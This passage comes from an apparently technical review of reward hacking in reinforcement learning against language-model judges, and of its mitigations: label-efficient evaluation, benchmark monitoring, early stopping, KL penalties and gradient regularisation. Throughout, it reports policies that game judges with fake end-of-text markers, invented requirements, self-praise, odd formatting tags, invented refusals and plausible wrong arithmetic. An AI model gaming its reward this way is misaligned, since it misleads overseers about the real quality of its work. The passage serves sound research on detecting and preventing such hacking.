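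Without any labels, a weaker judge may rank checkpoints backwards. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and accepts a checkpoint's answer if it matches the judge's own. An early checkpoint gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a later one gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The early checkpoint shares 15 of the judge's errors, so it matches the judge on 95 questions. The later one shares 5 and matches on 85, so the better checkpoint gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs for yes-or-no tasks when the evaluated models correctly answer every question the judge gets right.

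When questions have more than two possible answers, the reversal may be only partial, but it can still be serious. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-70B in place of the correct ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking of ten leading models was badly wrong. A judge that is right a fraction $r$ of the time can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to $1-r$. The order of two models is therefore guaranteed to be right only if their accuracies differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 percentage points for a judge that is right 85% of the time.

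In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often well below two even when GPT-4 judged weaker models such as Llama-3-70B. Graded scores saved somewhat more labels than yes-or-no verdicts, but the factor was still below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

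The limit is higher when judging is easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is four. Developers can also choose which answers to label instead of labelling at random. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes labelling only where two versions of a model differ, because identical answers can't change the comparison. If the two versions give the same answer to 80% of questions, only the other 20% are worth labelling. A judge can help choose which of these to label first. As long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of being labelled, a biased judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. This method works well for short answers but helps less with essays, because two versions will rarely write the same one.

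### Watching an outside benchmark

A related benchmark may still help detect reward hacking when the training tasks have no labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) paired each task with an outside benchmark and treated a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as a sign of hacking.

They also used the policy's answers to update the penalties during training. A large model looked for suspicious patterns and proposed a penalty only if it found evidence in at least two groups of answers. A smaller, faster judge then checked every new answer for those patterns. In a clinical counselling task, the system found 20 patterns, adding and retiring penalties as training went on. Using the smaller judge reduces the large model's work, but the system can penalise only what the large model recognises as a problem.

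A benchmark graded by a language model can also miss hacking, as Arena-Hard did with the policies of Liu and colleagues. In one set of runs, the policies inserted false end-of-text markers, invented user requirements that their answers met, and repeatedly praised themselves. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as real.

### Stopping early

If quality rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. This adds no computation during training beyond testing and storing checkpoints, but it gives up any real improvement that might have followed. Finding the peak also requires labels, because the judge's score keeps rising after it.

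The peak in accuracy can be hard to locate even with labels. In the judge-only runs of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66% and peaked at 72.6%. With 200 hidden tasks, a developer might not recognise the decline until most of that gain was lost. A rising false-positive rate could give an earlier warning, and the developer could then return to a checkpoint from before the rise. Wang's experiments had no useful peak, and the safest checkpoint was often the untrained policy.

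A theoretical limit on KL divergence would avoid the need to watch for a peak, but nobody has one that works across training runs. In full, the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for the gain in true quality is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2aM)\}},$$

where $K$ and $M$ are again the allowed divergence and the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $a$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 13.3 if $a$ is 1, but only 6.4 if $a$ is 0.001. A developer has no direct way to measure $a$, which is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

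Wang's measurements show a similar range. In the two pairings where Wang compared distances at the onset of reward hacking, a limit of 10 nats would have taken effect too late for one policy and been unnecessarily strict for the other.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving too far without setting a fixed stopping point. Training maximises the average judge score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ with score $r(y)$ would be proportional to

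$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is small, the penalty is weak and slight differences in score have a large effect. The table gives the optimum under four penalties for the earlier best-of-n example, where 40% of answers were correct but the 2% that were convincingly wrong scored slightly higher.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Average judge score |
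|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 3% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.91 |
| 0.03 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.99 |

A moderate penalty more than doubles accuracy here, but with a weak one, almost all answers are convincing errors. The judge's score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so choosing the penalty strength $\beta$ requires trusted labels, as does choosing a stopping point. The penalty also discourages a rare correct solution as much as an equally rare trick with the same score.

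The experimental results are mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked only like early stopping and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They left it out of their other reinforcement-learning runs. The penalty also failed to prevent hacking in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

A variant called reference resets periodically replaces the starting policy in the penalty with the current one. This lets the policy move further overall, but only gradually. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared resets with an ordinary KL penalty for summarising Reddit posts. Judged by the gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with the ordinary penalty. Resets did not improve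 the results of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another family (82.0% compared with 82.5%). They also require many more training steps.

### Avoiding fragile high scores

Ackermann and colleagues propose a more direct method, gradient regularisation. They reason that a hacked reward often depends on small details. If a wrong answer scores highly only because of odd formatting, a slight change could make its score drop sharply, while a good answer should keep most of its score when its wording changes slightly. The method therefore favours policies whose average score changes little when their parameters change slightly.

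The gradient measures how steeply the average score $J$ changes with the policy's parameters $\phi$. Gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on steepness. Calculating the effect of this penalty exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it. They calculate the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss (roughly the negative of the score), shift the parameters by a tiny step $\varepsilon g_1$, and calculate a second gradient $g_2$ using the same answers. They then return to the original parameters and update them with

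$$g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

They also prove a link between fragile scores and mistakes. Take pairs of answers that are similar, differing by at most $\delta$ on some measure of distance, and assume that true quality can differ by at most $L\delta$ within a pair. If the judge's scores nevertheless differ by more than some larger amount $G$, the judge must be exaggerating the difference. When such pairs make up a share $P$ of the policy's answer pairs, the judge's average error in predicting which answer is better, beyond what is unavoidable, is at least

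$$2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-G}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-L\delta}}\right)^2 P.$$

Reducing the share of such pairs therefore removes one source of error. The proof assumes that similar answers have similar quality, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Other parts of the proof treat answers as continuous quantities, but text is discrete.

The main test with a language-model judge used grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion. The judge received the correct answer along with the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also received small rewards for following the required format. In other runs, the correctness score came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, instead of from the judge. The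 table shows accuracy on the test problems after training.

| Source of the correctness reward | Policy | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the policies learned to add excessive brackets and invented formatting tags, which earned high scores from the judge even though it was given the correct answer. The larger policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse and did better than the KL penalty, but accuracy was still 8 to 15 points lower than in regularised runs with the reliable rule. The KL penalty also clearly reduced how much the smaller policy learned from the rule.

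These comparisons are less certain than the large differences make them look. The 0.5-billion-parameter figures are averages over three runs, but each 1.5-billion-parameter figure comes from a single run. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these experiments, and the gradient-regularised runs used a higher learning rate. Before training, the smaller policy solved only 3% of the problems, while Wang's model of the same size solved about 33%, so part of the policy's improvement probably came from learning the required format.

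The 0.5-billion-parameter policy also trained against Qwen judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters. On the same eight processors, a regularised run with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes and reached about the same accuracy as an unregularised run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, which took 88 minutes. Gradient regularisation adds little time because generating the answers takes much longer than updating the policy. In another mathematics experiment, regularisation increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

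A developer may be able to use a cheaper judge, but these experiments didn't test a judge weaker than its policy. Every judge had at least as many parameters as the policy it graded and saw the correct answer. A judge that has no reference answer and can't solve the problems might make errors that this method doesn't address.

The gradient could also serve as a warning that needs no labels, since it grew sharply in the unregularised runs as hacking began. But both the warning and gradient regularisation depend on the exploit's score dropping when its wording changes slightly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could encourage hacking if a judge consistently gives high scores to a broad range of wrong answers. They didn't see this in their experiments, but some exploits in other studies may be of this kind. Invented refusals fooled Liu and colleagues' judge on many different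 requests, and Zhou's policy produced ordinary-looking arithmetic errors that several judges accepted. Small changes in wording would probably not have lowered those scores much, so a steady gradient doesn't remove the need for hidden labels.
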